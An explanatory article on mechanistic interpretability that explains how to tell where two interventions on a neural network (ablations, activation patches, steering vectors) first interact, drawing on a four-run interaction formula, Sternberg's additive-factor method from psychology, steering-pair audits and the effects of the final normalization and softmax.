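# Finding the Layer Where Two Interventions on a Neural Network First Interact

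## What are two interacting interventions, and why does the layer matter?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how each component of a trained neural network contributes to its output. Researchers often do this by running a network on an input, changing a few of its activations (the numbers it computes along the way), and observing how the output changes. A deliberate change to the activations is called an intervention.

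Many experiments use one intervention at a time. When an experiment uses two at once, their joint effect often differs from the sum of their separate effects, and this difference is their interaction. At some layer of the network, a computation must receive the effects of both interventions and do something other than add them. That layer could be deep inside the network, where one learned influence might be weakening another. It could also be the last step, a piece of arithmetic that every output goes through. An experimenter who looks only at the output may see the same number in both cases.

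### From text to a prediction

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through the layers. Researchers call the running vector at a token's position the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it instead of replacing it.

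Each layer has two kinds of component. One kind, the attention head, moves information between positions. A head computes weights over the current position and the earlier ones (its attention pattern), then brings in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. A head can match the second "Aunt" with the first and carry "Sally" forward as the likely next word.

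The other component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. Some models use a gated MLP, such as the SwiGLU design in *Weight Patching* (2026). Gating means that one signal multiplies or switches another. A gated MLP computes two signals from the same vector and multiplies them together, so a signal near zero can suppress the other.

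The network normalizes the vector, roughly by dividing it by its overall size, before a head or an MLP receives it. If x is the residual stream entering a layer, then x + Attn(Norm(x)) is the residual stream after that layer's heads have added their output. The MLP likewise adds an output computed from its own normalized copy. A component can therefore affect components in later layers. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes how a first-layer head may write something into the stream that a second-layer head reads.

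*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the vector after the last layer as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that the attention blocks and MLPs added at that position. The network normalizes this sum one last time and multiplies it by a matrix (the unembedding) to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The last normalization, the unembedding and the softmax together form the output stage, and every influence on the output must pass through it.

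A policy network, which controls an agent, outputs a score for each action. The maze-solving network in Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, outputs probabilities for five actions: moving in each of four directions and doing nothing.

Researchers often measure effects before the softmax as a logit difference, which is the score of one answer or action minus the score of a rival. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most because, apart from normalization, what a component adds to the residual stream has an additive effect on the logit difference. By contrast, they estimate that the same 2-point increase in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

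### Three ways to intervene

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by overwriting its output with zeros or an average value. In a much-studied example, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, tends to complete the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end. Heimersheim and Nanda report that when researchers ablate one of these heads, a backup head that normally does little takes over some of the copying.

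Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another run. Lincroft and colleagues take a model that completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". They run it on a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower, copy the layer-20 activation at the token "Tower", and paste it into the Colosseum run at the same layer. The model then predicts "Paris". The two prompts differ in the landmark but share nearly everything else, including the language and the kind of question, which gives the experimenter control that ablation lacks.

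A steering vector is a fixed direction added to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) make one for sycophancy by averaging a model's activations over sycophantic responses and subtracting the average over non-sycophantic ones. They then add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer throughout generation. The method also works on agents. Mini and colleagues subtracted a "cheese vector" from their maze agent's activations, which made it less likely to head for a piece of cheese.

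### The four-run definition

Take any two interventions, A and B, and any number Y that summarizes the output, such as a logit difference. To find out whether the effects add, an experimenter needs four runs on the same input. Write Y00 for the run with neither intervention, Y10 for A alone, Y01 for B alone and Y11 for both. Then

interaction = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00.

Suppose the baseline logit difference is 0, A alone brings it to 2, B alone brings it to 1, and the two together bring it to 1.5. If the effects simply added, the double intervention would give the additive forecast of 2 + 1 − 0 = 3. The actual result is 1.5 lower, so the interaction is 1.5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −1.5. The interaction is also the difference between A's effect with B and its effect without B. A raises the logit difference by 2 without B but by only 0.5 with B, from 1 to 1.5, and 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.

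Real interactions can be this large. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) revisited the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Earlier researchers had identified 26 of them as the circuit for the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues knocked out heads by replacing their activations with those from a prompt with no repeated name. Knocking out the circuit lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 4.75 on average, and knocking out the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If these effects simply added, knocking out all 144 heads would lower it by 6.19. The actual drop was 3.68, which is smaller than the drop from knocking out the circuit alone.

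The formula above gives an interaction of about +2.5, because the logit difference ended up higher than forecast. The paper measures drops in logit difference, so it reports this figure as negative. The 118 outside heads help the model when the circuit is present and push it toward the wrong name when the circuit is gone. On 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs, knocking out everything did less damage than knocking out the circuit, so the average doesn't just reflect a few odd prompts.

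Two interventions can interact only through a nonlinear operation that receives the effects of both. The residual stream itself only adds, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that interaction vanishes when the route from the residual stream to the measured output is affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). In a transformer, the normalizations, attention heads and MLPs in every layer are nonlinear, as is the output stage.

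### Two explanations for one number

The question matters more when A and B act on drives, which are learned internal influences that push an agent toward one kind of outcome. *Shard theory*, a research program on how reinforcement learning shapes values, describes agents as collections of influences on decisions, each activated in certain contexts, the more sophisticated of which might negotiate with one another.

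For example, a delivery robot might have one drive toward its charger and another toward the customer's address. At one junction, both destinations are to the right, and Y is the logit for turning right minus the logit for turning left. Intervention A strengthens the charging drive, B strengthens the delivery drive, and the four runs give the same numbers as before, 0, 2, 1 and 1.5.

In the output-stage explanation, the two interventions act independently until the end of the network, where their effects of 2 and 1 add to 3. Applying both also makes the final vector twice as long as in the other three runs. The last normalization divides by that length, so the combined effect becomes 1.5. The length can double even if the interventions' changes to the final vector simply add, but each change would have to be at least as long as the original vector, which takes a strong intervention.

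In the gating explanation, some component in an earlier layer responds to the delivery drive by reducing the charging drive. If it lets a quarter of the charging drive through, the output stage receives 0.5 from charging and 1 from delivery. With no change in the vector's size, the logit difference is 1.5.

| Run | Output-stage explanation | Gating explanation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
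| Neither | 0 ÷ 1 | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| A alone (charging) | 2 ÷ 1 | 2 + 0 | 2 |
| B alone (delivery) | 1 ÷ 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| Both | (2 + 1) ÷ 2 | ¼ × 2 + 1 | 1.5 |

The outputs match in every row, but the robots work differently. Under the output-stage explanation, charging contributes 1 and delivery 0.5 in the double run, so charging mostly controls the robot. Under the gating explanation, the shares are reversed. The two robots would also respond differently to further changes. Normalization shrinks everything in the vector equally, so a large vector unrelated to delivery could weaken the charging push just as well. The gate responds specifically to the delivery drive and does not change other influences.

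Only the gating robot could have an arbitration mechanism, which would take in the strengths of competing drives and set how much each one controls the output. The output-stage robot has just two drives and a division. The layer matters because it distinguishes the two robots: activations depart from simple addition at the gate, partway up the stack, in the gating robot, but keep adding until the last normalization in the output-stage robot.

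However, an early interaction doesn't by itself prove arbitration. The backup heads in GPT-2 depend on what other heads are doing, in a task where nothing resembling two drives competes. The four runs also measure only how interventions A and B interact. A conclusion about charging and delivery also requires that A acts on one drive and B on the other.

Published results from steering with two vectors are easy to read as arbitration. Zeng and colleagues steered the language model Qwen3-8B toward all 171 pairs of 19 personality and style traits, such as sarcasm and optimism. They added both vectors at layer 20, each at the highest strength they had tried, and had a second language model score the text for each trait from 0 to 100. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points compared with steering toward it alone. A pair was dominant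 if one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other lost more than 20 points, and destructive if both lost more than 20. Some pairs of traits that the model doesn't show by default were destructive, but no pair that included a default trait was.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports something similar. Applying two vectors at once reduced the expression of the traits by at least 15% under every method of combining them, and one trait often dominated the other. The paper suggests that putting both vectors in the same layer may let the model balance competing effects. But "dominant" and "balance" describe what a gate would do, and both papers only scored finished text, which the model produced after both interventions had passed through the output stage. Those scores can't show whether the interventions interacted before that stage.

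## Can behaviour alone show where two influences meet?

Psychologists faced this problem too. They could vary what a person saw and time the response, but they couldn't observe the steps in between. In *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), Saul Sternberg proposed a way to infer those steps from reaction times. His additive-factor method compares the same four conditions as the interaction formula, but it uses people's reaction times instead of a network's logits.

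In one classic experiment, people saw a series of digits and then had to decide whether another digit, the probe, had been in it. They took longer when the probe was degraded and when the series was longer. *Additive Effects of Item-Specific and Congruency Sequence Effects* recounts that the two delays added together, and that Sternberg therefore concluded they arose in separate stages of processing. For example, a person might finish reading the probe before starting to search memory for it.

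### From stages to additive effects, and back

The argument has two premises. One is that the mind works in stages, each of which finishes before the next begins, so that the reaction time is the sum of the stage durations. The other is selective influence, which means that each experimental factor changes the duration of one stage and leaves the others alone. If factor F acts only on one stage and factor G only on another, then, as Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, writes it,

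mean reaction time = u(F) + v(G),

where u and v are the mean durations of the two stages. Changing F adds the same amount whatever the level of G, so the interaction is zero. This holds even if the two durations are correlated, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means.

Researchers then reason in the other direction, from reaction times to stages. *Reading Aloud* gives the usual rule that two factors influence separate stages if their effects on mean reaction time are additive, and share at least one stage if they interact. The premises guarantee that separate stages produce additive effects, but they don't rule out other causes of additive effects, and an interaction shows only that at least one premise is false. Sternberg notes that the experiment tests both premises together, so a researcher may learn less from a failed prediction than from a successful one. Because an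 interaction is a failed prediction, this is a problem for anyone trying to find where two influences meet.

### Interactions without a shared stage

Schweickert (1978), in *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method*, dropped the assumption that processes run one after another. He borrowed a technique for scheduling projects, in which some processes run at the same time and each starts only when those it depends on have finished. The reaction time is then the total duration of the longest path from stimulus to response. A process off that path has slack, the amount of time it can overrun without delaying the response.

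Suppose that A prolongs process X by 100 milliseconds and B prolongs process Y by 100. Neither factor touches the other's process, but the interaction depends on the schedule (all times in milliseconds):

| Schedule | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (200), then Y (200) | 400 | 500 | 500 | 600 | 0 |
| X (400) alongside Y (400) | 400 | 500 | 500 | 500 | −100 |
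| X (200), then Y (200), alongside Z (500) | 500 | 500 | 500 | 600 | +100 |

When X and Y run side by side, the response can't begin until the slower one finishes, so a second delay adds no time. In the last schedule, process Z hides either delay alone but not both together. These interactions arise where the paths join, much as the output stage created the interaction in one of the delivery robots. Schweickert warned researchers not to assume that interacting factors affect the same process.

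*Additive factors and stages of mental processes in task networks* (Schweickert, Fisher and Goldstein, 2010) recovers part of the old rule by redefining a stage to allow several processes, some of them concurrent. Factors in different stages still have additive effects, but factors acting on different processes in the same stage may or may not interact. An interaction therefore narrows the search to one stage, though that stage could be a large part of the system.

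A transformer resembles one of these networks more than a chain. Its layers run in order, but the residual stream carries each layer's output past later layers to the output stage. Selective influence is also hard to arrange, since every later component can read a vector added partway through. Unlike durations in a sequence, trait scores and probabilities don't have to add, and effects that add on one scale can interact on another.

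### Additive effects without stages

Additive effects can have explanations other than separate stages, and Roberts and Sternberg examined two of them in 1993. In the alternate-pathways model, a person takes one of two routes on each trial, and F slows only one route while G slows only the other. If people take F's route half the time, a delay of 100 milliseconds there raises the mean by 50 milliseconds, regardless of G. The mean effects therefore add, although no single trial contains both. In the cascade model, each process passes on partial results as soon as it has any, so there are no discrete stages, but the mean effects can still add.

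Average times couldn't distinguish these models, so Roberts and Sternberg compared whole distributions. Under the alternate-pathways model, pooling the times from the "neither" and "both" conditions should give the same distribution as pooling the times from the two single-factor conditions, because each pool contains the slow and fast versions of each route equally often. Under the stage model, if stage durations are independent, adding a random "neither" time to a random "both" time should give the same distribution as adding together one random time from each single-factor condition. Four experiments supported the stage model and contradicted the other two.

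All three models assume that F and G change different processes, so even before those tests, additive effects were better evidence for separate processes than for processes in series. *Additive factors do not imply discrete processing stages* (Stafford and Gurney, 2011) challenged even the inference to separate processes. It used the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word, such as "red" in green letters, and name the colour of the letters. People are slower when the word doesn't match the colour and when the colour is paler, and in the human data these two delays added. Stafford and Gurney argued that existing single-stage models, one of them a neural network, could account for this additivity.

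Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, replied that their simulated effects didn't add. If they had, the extra time for a mismatched word, compared with a neutral one, would have been the same at all five levels of colour saturation. From palest to strongest, it was 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 in the model's arbitrary units. He also found the model implausible, because in it a pale colour delays the reading of the word as well as the recognition of the colour. People probably recognize a word by its brightness contrast, which the experimenters had held fixed. The results were similar when the experimenters showed a white word away from the colour patch, though the patch's colour could hardly have affected the reading of that word.

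The reply seriously weakens the simulation, but Sternberg agrees with the title of Stafford and Gurney's paper. In his view, additive effects support the hypothesis of stages with selective influence but don't imply it. He disputes that their single process produces additive effects at all. Besner, Wartak and Robidoux (2008) examined Plaut and Booth's broader claim that a single network model of word recognition produces both additive effects and interactions. In the model, a word's legibility and its frequency in the language have additive effects, while legibility interacts with whether a related word came just before. If that claim is right, the same network can produce an interaction or none, depending on which factors an experimenter chooses.

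Even a sound inference that two influences affect separate stages wouldn't show where they act, because a stage, in Sternberg's sense, is a period of processing and not a part of the machine. For example, a reader who revises a first impression of a letter may use the same letter-recognition machinery in two stages.

### Steering a model toward two traits

Experiments that steer language models with two vectors and score the text face the same problem as the psychologists, but usually lack their four conditions. In the audit of Qwen3-8B, Zeng and colleagues classed 64 of the 171 trait pairs as constructive (both traits held up), 67 as dominant (one held up and the other fell) and 40 as destructive (both fell).

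These labels compare a trait's score under both vectors with its score under its own vector alone. They ignore its scores without steering and with only the other trait's vector. Suppose a trait scores 35 without steering, 75 with its own vector and 5 with only the other trait's vector. The additive forecast is 75 + 5 − 35 = 45. If the trait scores 45 under both vectors, the interaction is zero. But the trait has lost 30 points, more than the audit's limit of 20, and if the other trait loses as much, the pair is labelled destructive. A pair can also be labelled constructive when there is an interaction. If a trait scores 10 without steering, 70 with its own vector and 40 with only the other trait's vector, the forecast is 100. A joint score of 70 is 30 points below the forecast, although the trait has lost nothing compared with its own vector alone.

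The audit's main finding about pairs depends on dividing the traits into two kinds. A "natural" trait scores at least 70 without steering, and its vector adds no more than 10 points on average. A "steerable" trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10. Three of the 19 traits were natural and 16 were steerable. All 40 destructive pairs were among the 120 that combined two steerable traits. Of the 48 mixed pairs, 26 were constructive and 22 were dominant. All three natural pairs were constructive.

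Zeng and colleagues describe the natural trait as an anchor, but at least part of the pattern has a more ordinary explanation. A natural trait barely depends on its vector, so weakening both vectors affects it little, while a steerable trait can lose most of what its vector gave it. This would be true whether a gate or a normalization weakened the vectors. The 51 pairs with a natural trait also all involve the same three traits, so they provide much less evidence than 51 independent tests would.

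The vectors in destructive pairs pointed partly the same way on average, so they weren't generally cancelling each other out. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones. Angry and evil, for instance, made a destructive pair. Adding two vectors that point partly the same way produces a longer vector, which may simply push the model too far from its normal activations. The audit included no random vectors of matching length to test this. If adding a random vector lowered a trait's score as much as adding a second trait's vector did, competition between traits would be a poor explanation. Zeng and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour.

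*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* compared ways of combining two steering vectors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the average drop in trait score compared with steering with one vector, and the coherence of the text. Both scales run to 100, and the paper treats coherence below 75 as too low.

| Method | Qwen: points lost | Qwen: coherence | Llama: points lost | Llama: coherence |
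|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the second vector's overlap with the first, then add | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Several of these losses could occur even if the two vectors did not interact. Averaging two tuned vectors halves the strength of each, so the right comparison would be each vector alone at half strength. The equal-length methods give each vector roughly the strength of an average vector with a coefficient of 1, while the single-trait tuning covered coefficients up to about 5. Removing the overlap changes the second vector. Only the different-layers method keeps both vectors at their tuned strengths, but it produced text with coherence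 scores of 40.5 and 47.7, and partly incoherent text can score badly on almost any trait.

In an earlier study, *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on two-choice questions about five behaviours. They merged the five steering vectors in several ways and injected the result at layer 15. The effects were often smaller than with single vectors and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Injecting the vectors separately, one per layer from 11 to 15, worked better. Short-sightedness and wealth seeking then shifted about as much as under single steering, but the shifts in agreeableness and anti-immigration views were smaller and more erratic.

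van der Weij and colleagues had expected separate injection to cause interactions, since a vector at layer 11 enters activations that a vector at layer 10 has already changed. But they applied all five vectors together, so the experiment can't assign a loss to any pair. Strong steering also made the model give the same answer to every question. This drives the score for every behaviour toward one half, whatever is happening to the behaviours inside the network.

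### Where the interaction could still be

The set-up of such an experiment rules out some places where the interaction could arise. Zeng and colleagues added both vectors at layer 20, and addition can't create an interaction. For the first token of the response, everything below that layer is identical in all four runs. Any interaction at that token must therefore arise in the heads, MLPs and normalizations above layer 20 or in the output stage, and the trait scores can't narrow the location further.

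For the rest of the response, even the lower layers can again contribute to the interaction, because the model reads each token it has produced before choosing the next. If the two vectors together tip an early word toward sarcasm, every layer then processes a different text. Part of the interaction may also come from the judging model, which scores the text from 0 to 100. Two influences that add perfectly inside the steered model can fail to add on a bounded scale.

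So a "dominant" pair could result from a gate at layer 25, the final normalization, one early word or the judge. Additive scores would also be ambiguous, because two interactions of opposite sign can cancel before the output. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires running the model on the same fixed text and measuring the activations between layer 20 and the logits.

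## How much interaction can the final normalization and softmax create?

The output stage is the easiest place to look for an interaction because it performs only a few operations, and an experimenter can calculate the effect of each.

### The softmax

With two options, the softmax output depends only on the logit difference y, and the probability of the first option is 1 / (1 + exp(−y)).

Suppose the logit difference is 0 at baseline, 2 under A alone, 2 under B alone and 4 under both, so the effects add exactly. The corresponding probabilities are 0.500, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.982, which gives an interaction in probability of 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.500 = −0.280. The first increase of 2 in the logit difference raises the probability by 0.381, but the second raises it by only 0.101 because the probability is already close to 1.

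The result depends heavily on the baseline. In the first three rows of this table, A and B each add 2 to the logit difference, and in the last row they each add 20.

| Logit differences (neither, A, B, both) | Probabilities | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4, −2, −2, 0 | 0.018, 0.119, 0.119, 0.500 | +0.280 |
| −2, 0, 0, 2 | 0.119, 0.500, 0.500, 0.881 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 2, 4 | 0.500, 0.881, 0.881, 0.982 | −0.280 |
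| −10, 10, 10, 30 | 0.000, 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 | −1.000 |

The same two interventions can therefore seem to strengthen each other, have no effect on each other or weaken each other, depending only on the option's initial probability. When the logit differences add, the interaction in probability can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1.

Measuring the logit difference avoids this problem. Subtracting one option's log-probability from the other's gives the same quantity, because the softmax total cancels. The softmax can still create an interaction in a single log-probability, which is −0.457 in the 0, 2, 2, 4 example. A related problem affects methods that divide an output among a network's components. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) stops at the logits partly because the gradient through the softmax vanishes when the model gives one next token a probability near 1.

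### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

An interaction is removable if applying some strictly increasing function to Y makes it zero. For example, if the four outcomes are 0, 2, 2 and 3, the interaction is −1. A function that leaves 0 and 2 unchanged and maps 3 to 4 removes it.

An increasing function can stretch or shrink the gaps between outcomes, but it can't reorder them. If A raises Y without B and lowers Y with B, no such function can make the effects add. The same is true if A has no effect without B and some effect with B. With four runs, an interaction is removable exactly when A changes Y in the same direction whether or not B is present, and B does the same whether or not A is present.

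A removable interaction is weak evidence of anything inside the network, because the experimenter's choice of scale could have produced it. The delivery robot's interaction isn't removable, since strengthening the delivery drive raised the logit difference from 0 to 1 on its own but lowered it from 2 to 1.5 when the charging drive was also stronger.

The softmax can cause a reversal like this only when there are three or more options, because an option's probability then depends on several logit differences at once. Suppose three tokens have logits of 0, 2 and −2, and each intervention lowers the second token's logit by 4 and raises the third's by 2. Either intervention alone raises the first token's probability from 0.117 to 0.468, but both together bring it back to 0.119. The second token has become unlikely and the third has become likely, even though every logit has changed additively.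 A language model's softmax covers thousands of tokens, so a reversal rules out the softmax as the cause if it appears in a logit difference, but not if it appears only in one token's probability.

### The final normalization

Most language models use one of two normalizations. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, define them for a vector h with d coordinates:

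LayerNorm(h) = γ × (h − μ) / σ + β, where μ is the mean of the coordinates and σ = √(mean of (hᵢ − μ)² + ε);

RMSNorm(h) = γ × h / r, where r = √(mean of hᵢ² + ε).

γ and β are learned vectors that scale and shift each coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by γ and adding β are affine, so they can't create an interaction. Dividing by σ or r can create one, because both depend on the whole vector. Apart from ε, r is the vector's length divided by √d, and σ is the same quantity after subtracting the mean.

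In a small example of this effect, the final vector is (0, 0, 3) at baseline, A adds (4, 0, 0), and B adds (0, 4, 0). The output stage divides the vector by its length, and the logit difference is the sum of the first two coordinates.

| Run | Final vector | Length | Output | Output with length frozen at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | (4, 0, 3) | 5 | 0.8 | 1.333 |
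| B alone | (0, 4, 3) | 5 | 0.8 | 1.333 |
| Both | (4, 4, 3) | 6.403 | 1.249 | 2.667 |

The interaction is 1.249 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.351, or 22% of the additive forecast of 1.6. The output can't reach that forecast, because the first two coordinates of a unit vector sum to at most √2 ≈ 1.414. Freezing the length at 3 makes the interaction exactly zero.

The interaction is this large because A and B are long compared with the baseline vector, so it is a concern when steering is strong. If the baseline were (0, 0, 30), the same interventions would barely change the vector's length, and the interaction would be less than 1% of the forecast.

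*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how normalization scales down all the other components when one contributes more. This is the same proportional weakening that affected the output-stage robot.

The division can even reverse the direction of an intervention's effect. In *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed that one division by length, placed between linear maps, can compute "exclusive or", which asks whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Expressed as two interventions, A and B, their construction starts from the vector (0, 0.5) and outputs the second coordinate after the division. A adds 0.707 to the first coordinate and B subtracts 0.707 from it. Either one alone lengthens the vector and reduces the output from 1 to 0.577, but together they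 cancel and the output returns to 1. A therefore lowers the output without B and raises it with B, although neither intervention changes the second coordinate before the division. So a reversal in the logit difference, which the softmax can't explain, could still come from normalization.

However, RMSNorm can't change which option comes out on top, because it divides every logit by the same positive number and the softmax preserves their order. If the sum of the two interventions' effects gives a final vector that favours turning right, the robot's most likely action is to turn right, whatever the vector's length. So if the actual double run favours turning left, an earlier layer must be responsible. LayerNorm can change the top option in a close contest, because it adds a constant, β, that the division doesn't shrink. A constant added in the unembedding can do the same.

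### Dividing an interaction among the steps

These facts lead to a simple accounting procedure. The experimenter saves the final residual stream from each of the four runs and computes the interaction three times:

1. on the logit difference, using the normalization scale from the baseline run in all four cases;
2. on the logit difference, using each run's own scale;
3. on the probabilities.

With the scale frozen, the map from the final residual stream to the logits is affine, so any interaction at step 1 comes from earlier layers. The change from step 1 to step 2 comes from the final division, and the change from step 2 to step 3 comes from the softmax. Because no layers follow the final normalization, the procedure needs no extra runs. Researchers already freeze this scale for other purposes. For example, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) freezes it to split a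 token's logit into additive contributions from each part of the network.

The procedure separates the two delivery robots, whose outputs were identical:

| Interaction measured on | Output-stage robot | Gating robot |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, scale frozen | 0 | −1.5 |
| Logit difference, true scale | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Probability of turning right | −0.294 | −0.294 |

The last row is in different units from the others, so an experimenter can't find the softmax's share by subtracting −1.5 from −0.294 and should instead express every forecast as a probability. Adding the robots' probabilities gives a forecast of 0.881 + 0.731 − 0.500 = 1.112 for the double run, which is impossible. Adding the logit differences gives 3, which the softmax turns into 0.953. The actual probability is 0.818. The softmax therefore accounts for 0.953 − 1.112 = −0.159 of the interaction in both robots. The other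 −0.135 comes from normalization in one robot and from the gate in the other.

The size of any interaction found in step 1 depends on which run supplied the frozen scale, because dividing by a larger scale makes the interaction smaller. The choice of run doesn't affect the interaction's sign or whether it is exactly zero.

The other problem, which is harder to notice, is that an earlier layer might respond to the double intervention by writing a long vector into the residual stream, in a direction that doesn't affect the logit difference. Step 1 would then show no interaction, and in step 2 the experimenter would attribute the whole interaction to the final division, although the extra length came from the earlier layer. To check for this, the experimenter can add the final vectors from the two single runs, subtract the baseline vector, and compare the length of the result with that of the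 double run's final vector. If the double run's vector is much longer, the interaction began in an earlier layer. In the small example above, both vectors are (4, 4, 3).

### How large is the effect in real language models?

Researchers first noticed the final normalization's influence in experiments with single ablations. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for an ablated component. They found that some of the compensation came from LayerNorm, although they had expected nearly all of it to come from later heads and MLPs.

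They ablated one attention head at a time by replacing its output with the output it produces on unrelated text. They then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head contributes to that logit through the output stage. If the direct effect falls by 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

To isolate the normalization, they considered a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP work side by side. Nothing comes after such a head except the output stage. If S is the normalization scale before the ablation and S′ is the scale after it, then

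change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Removing a head's output usually shortens the final vector, so S′ is smaller than S and dividing by S′ enlarges the remaining contributions. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 1 and S/S′ is 1.02. The smaller divisor adds 0.2 to the logit, and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 1.02, so the logit falls by 0.82.

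Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, across a million tokens of its training data. They kept the 2% of tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% with its average output, and on all of them with zeros. For another last-layer head, substituting zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping.

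Across several models, they estimated that LayerNorm's self-repair averaged around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. This figure is rough. They counted only the top 2% of tokens and capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because the uncapped values were extreme. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. They treat it as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

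The interaction between two interventions can be much smaller than the 30% effect on single ablations. Suppose a second intervention B raises the logit by b without changing the vector's length. The formula gives an interaction of (S/S′ − 1) × b. If S/S′ is 1.02 and b is 2, the interaction is only 0.04. Self-repair is larger because the ratio multiplies the whole original logit, not just what B added.

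Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues made a second measurement in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). For each head in GPT-2 small, they removed the head's output from the final residual stream and computed the change in the correct token's logit, once with the normalization scale frozen and once with it recomputed. On average, the two results differed by 49% of the true effect.

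That probably overstates the problem for most experiments. Removing an output completely is zero ablation, which can change the scale more than other kinds of ablation. Rushing and Nanda also subtracted the average logit before measuring, because a shift common to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Baroni and colleagues' formula has no such step, so some of the 49% may be such a shift.

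Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using the same four conditions as the interaction formula. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, they measured how much ablating each head changed the logits, first in the intact model and then after removing the three main name-mover heads. Ablating the known backup heads changed the logits more once the name-movers were gone. They then repeated the ablations with every LayerNorm's divisor frozen at its value from the intact run.

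With the normalizations frozen, the backup heads kept 81% of their growth in importance, so changes in scale can't explain most of it. The average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero, which made the backups stand out more. Gong and colleagues compare the sizes of effects, which isn't quite the same as the interaction defined here. They also froze the normalizations inside the layers along with the last one, so we can't attribute the missing 19% to the output stage alone.

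### Models without normalization

Since 2024, researchers have also produced models that don't rescale their vectors at all, rather than only freezing the scale in a calculation. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) did this for GPT-2 small, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to the whole GPT-2 family, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced σ with a fixed average, one normalization at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. On filtered test text, the resulting models' loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with normalization. The gap between the frozen and true effects of a head fell from 49% to zero, as it must when the scale is constant.

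Kanavalau and colleagues made two versions of each GPT-2 model. One keeps only the final normalization, and the other has none. They faded the normalizations out together, gradually shifting the weight from the usual division to a fixed rescaling. This table gives each version's loss on web text, where lower is better:

| Model | All normalizations kept | Only the final one kept | None kept |
|---|---|---|---|
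| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

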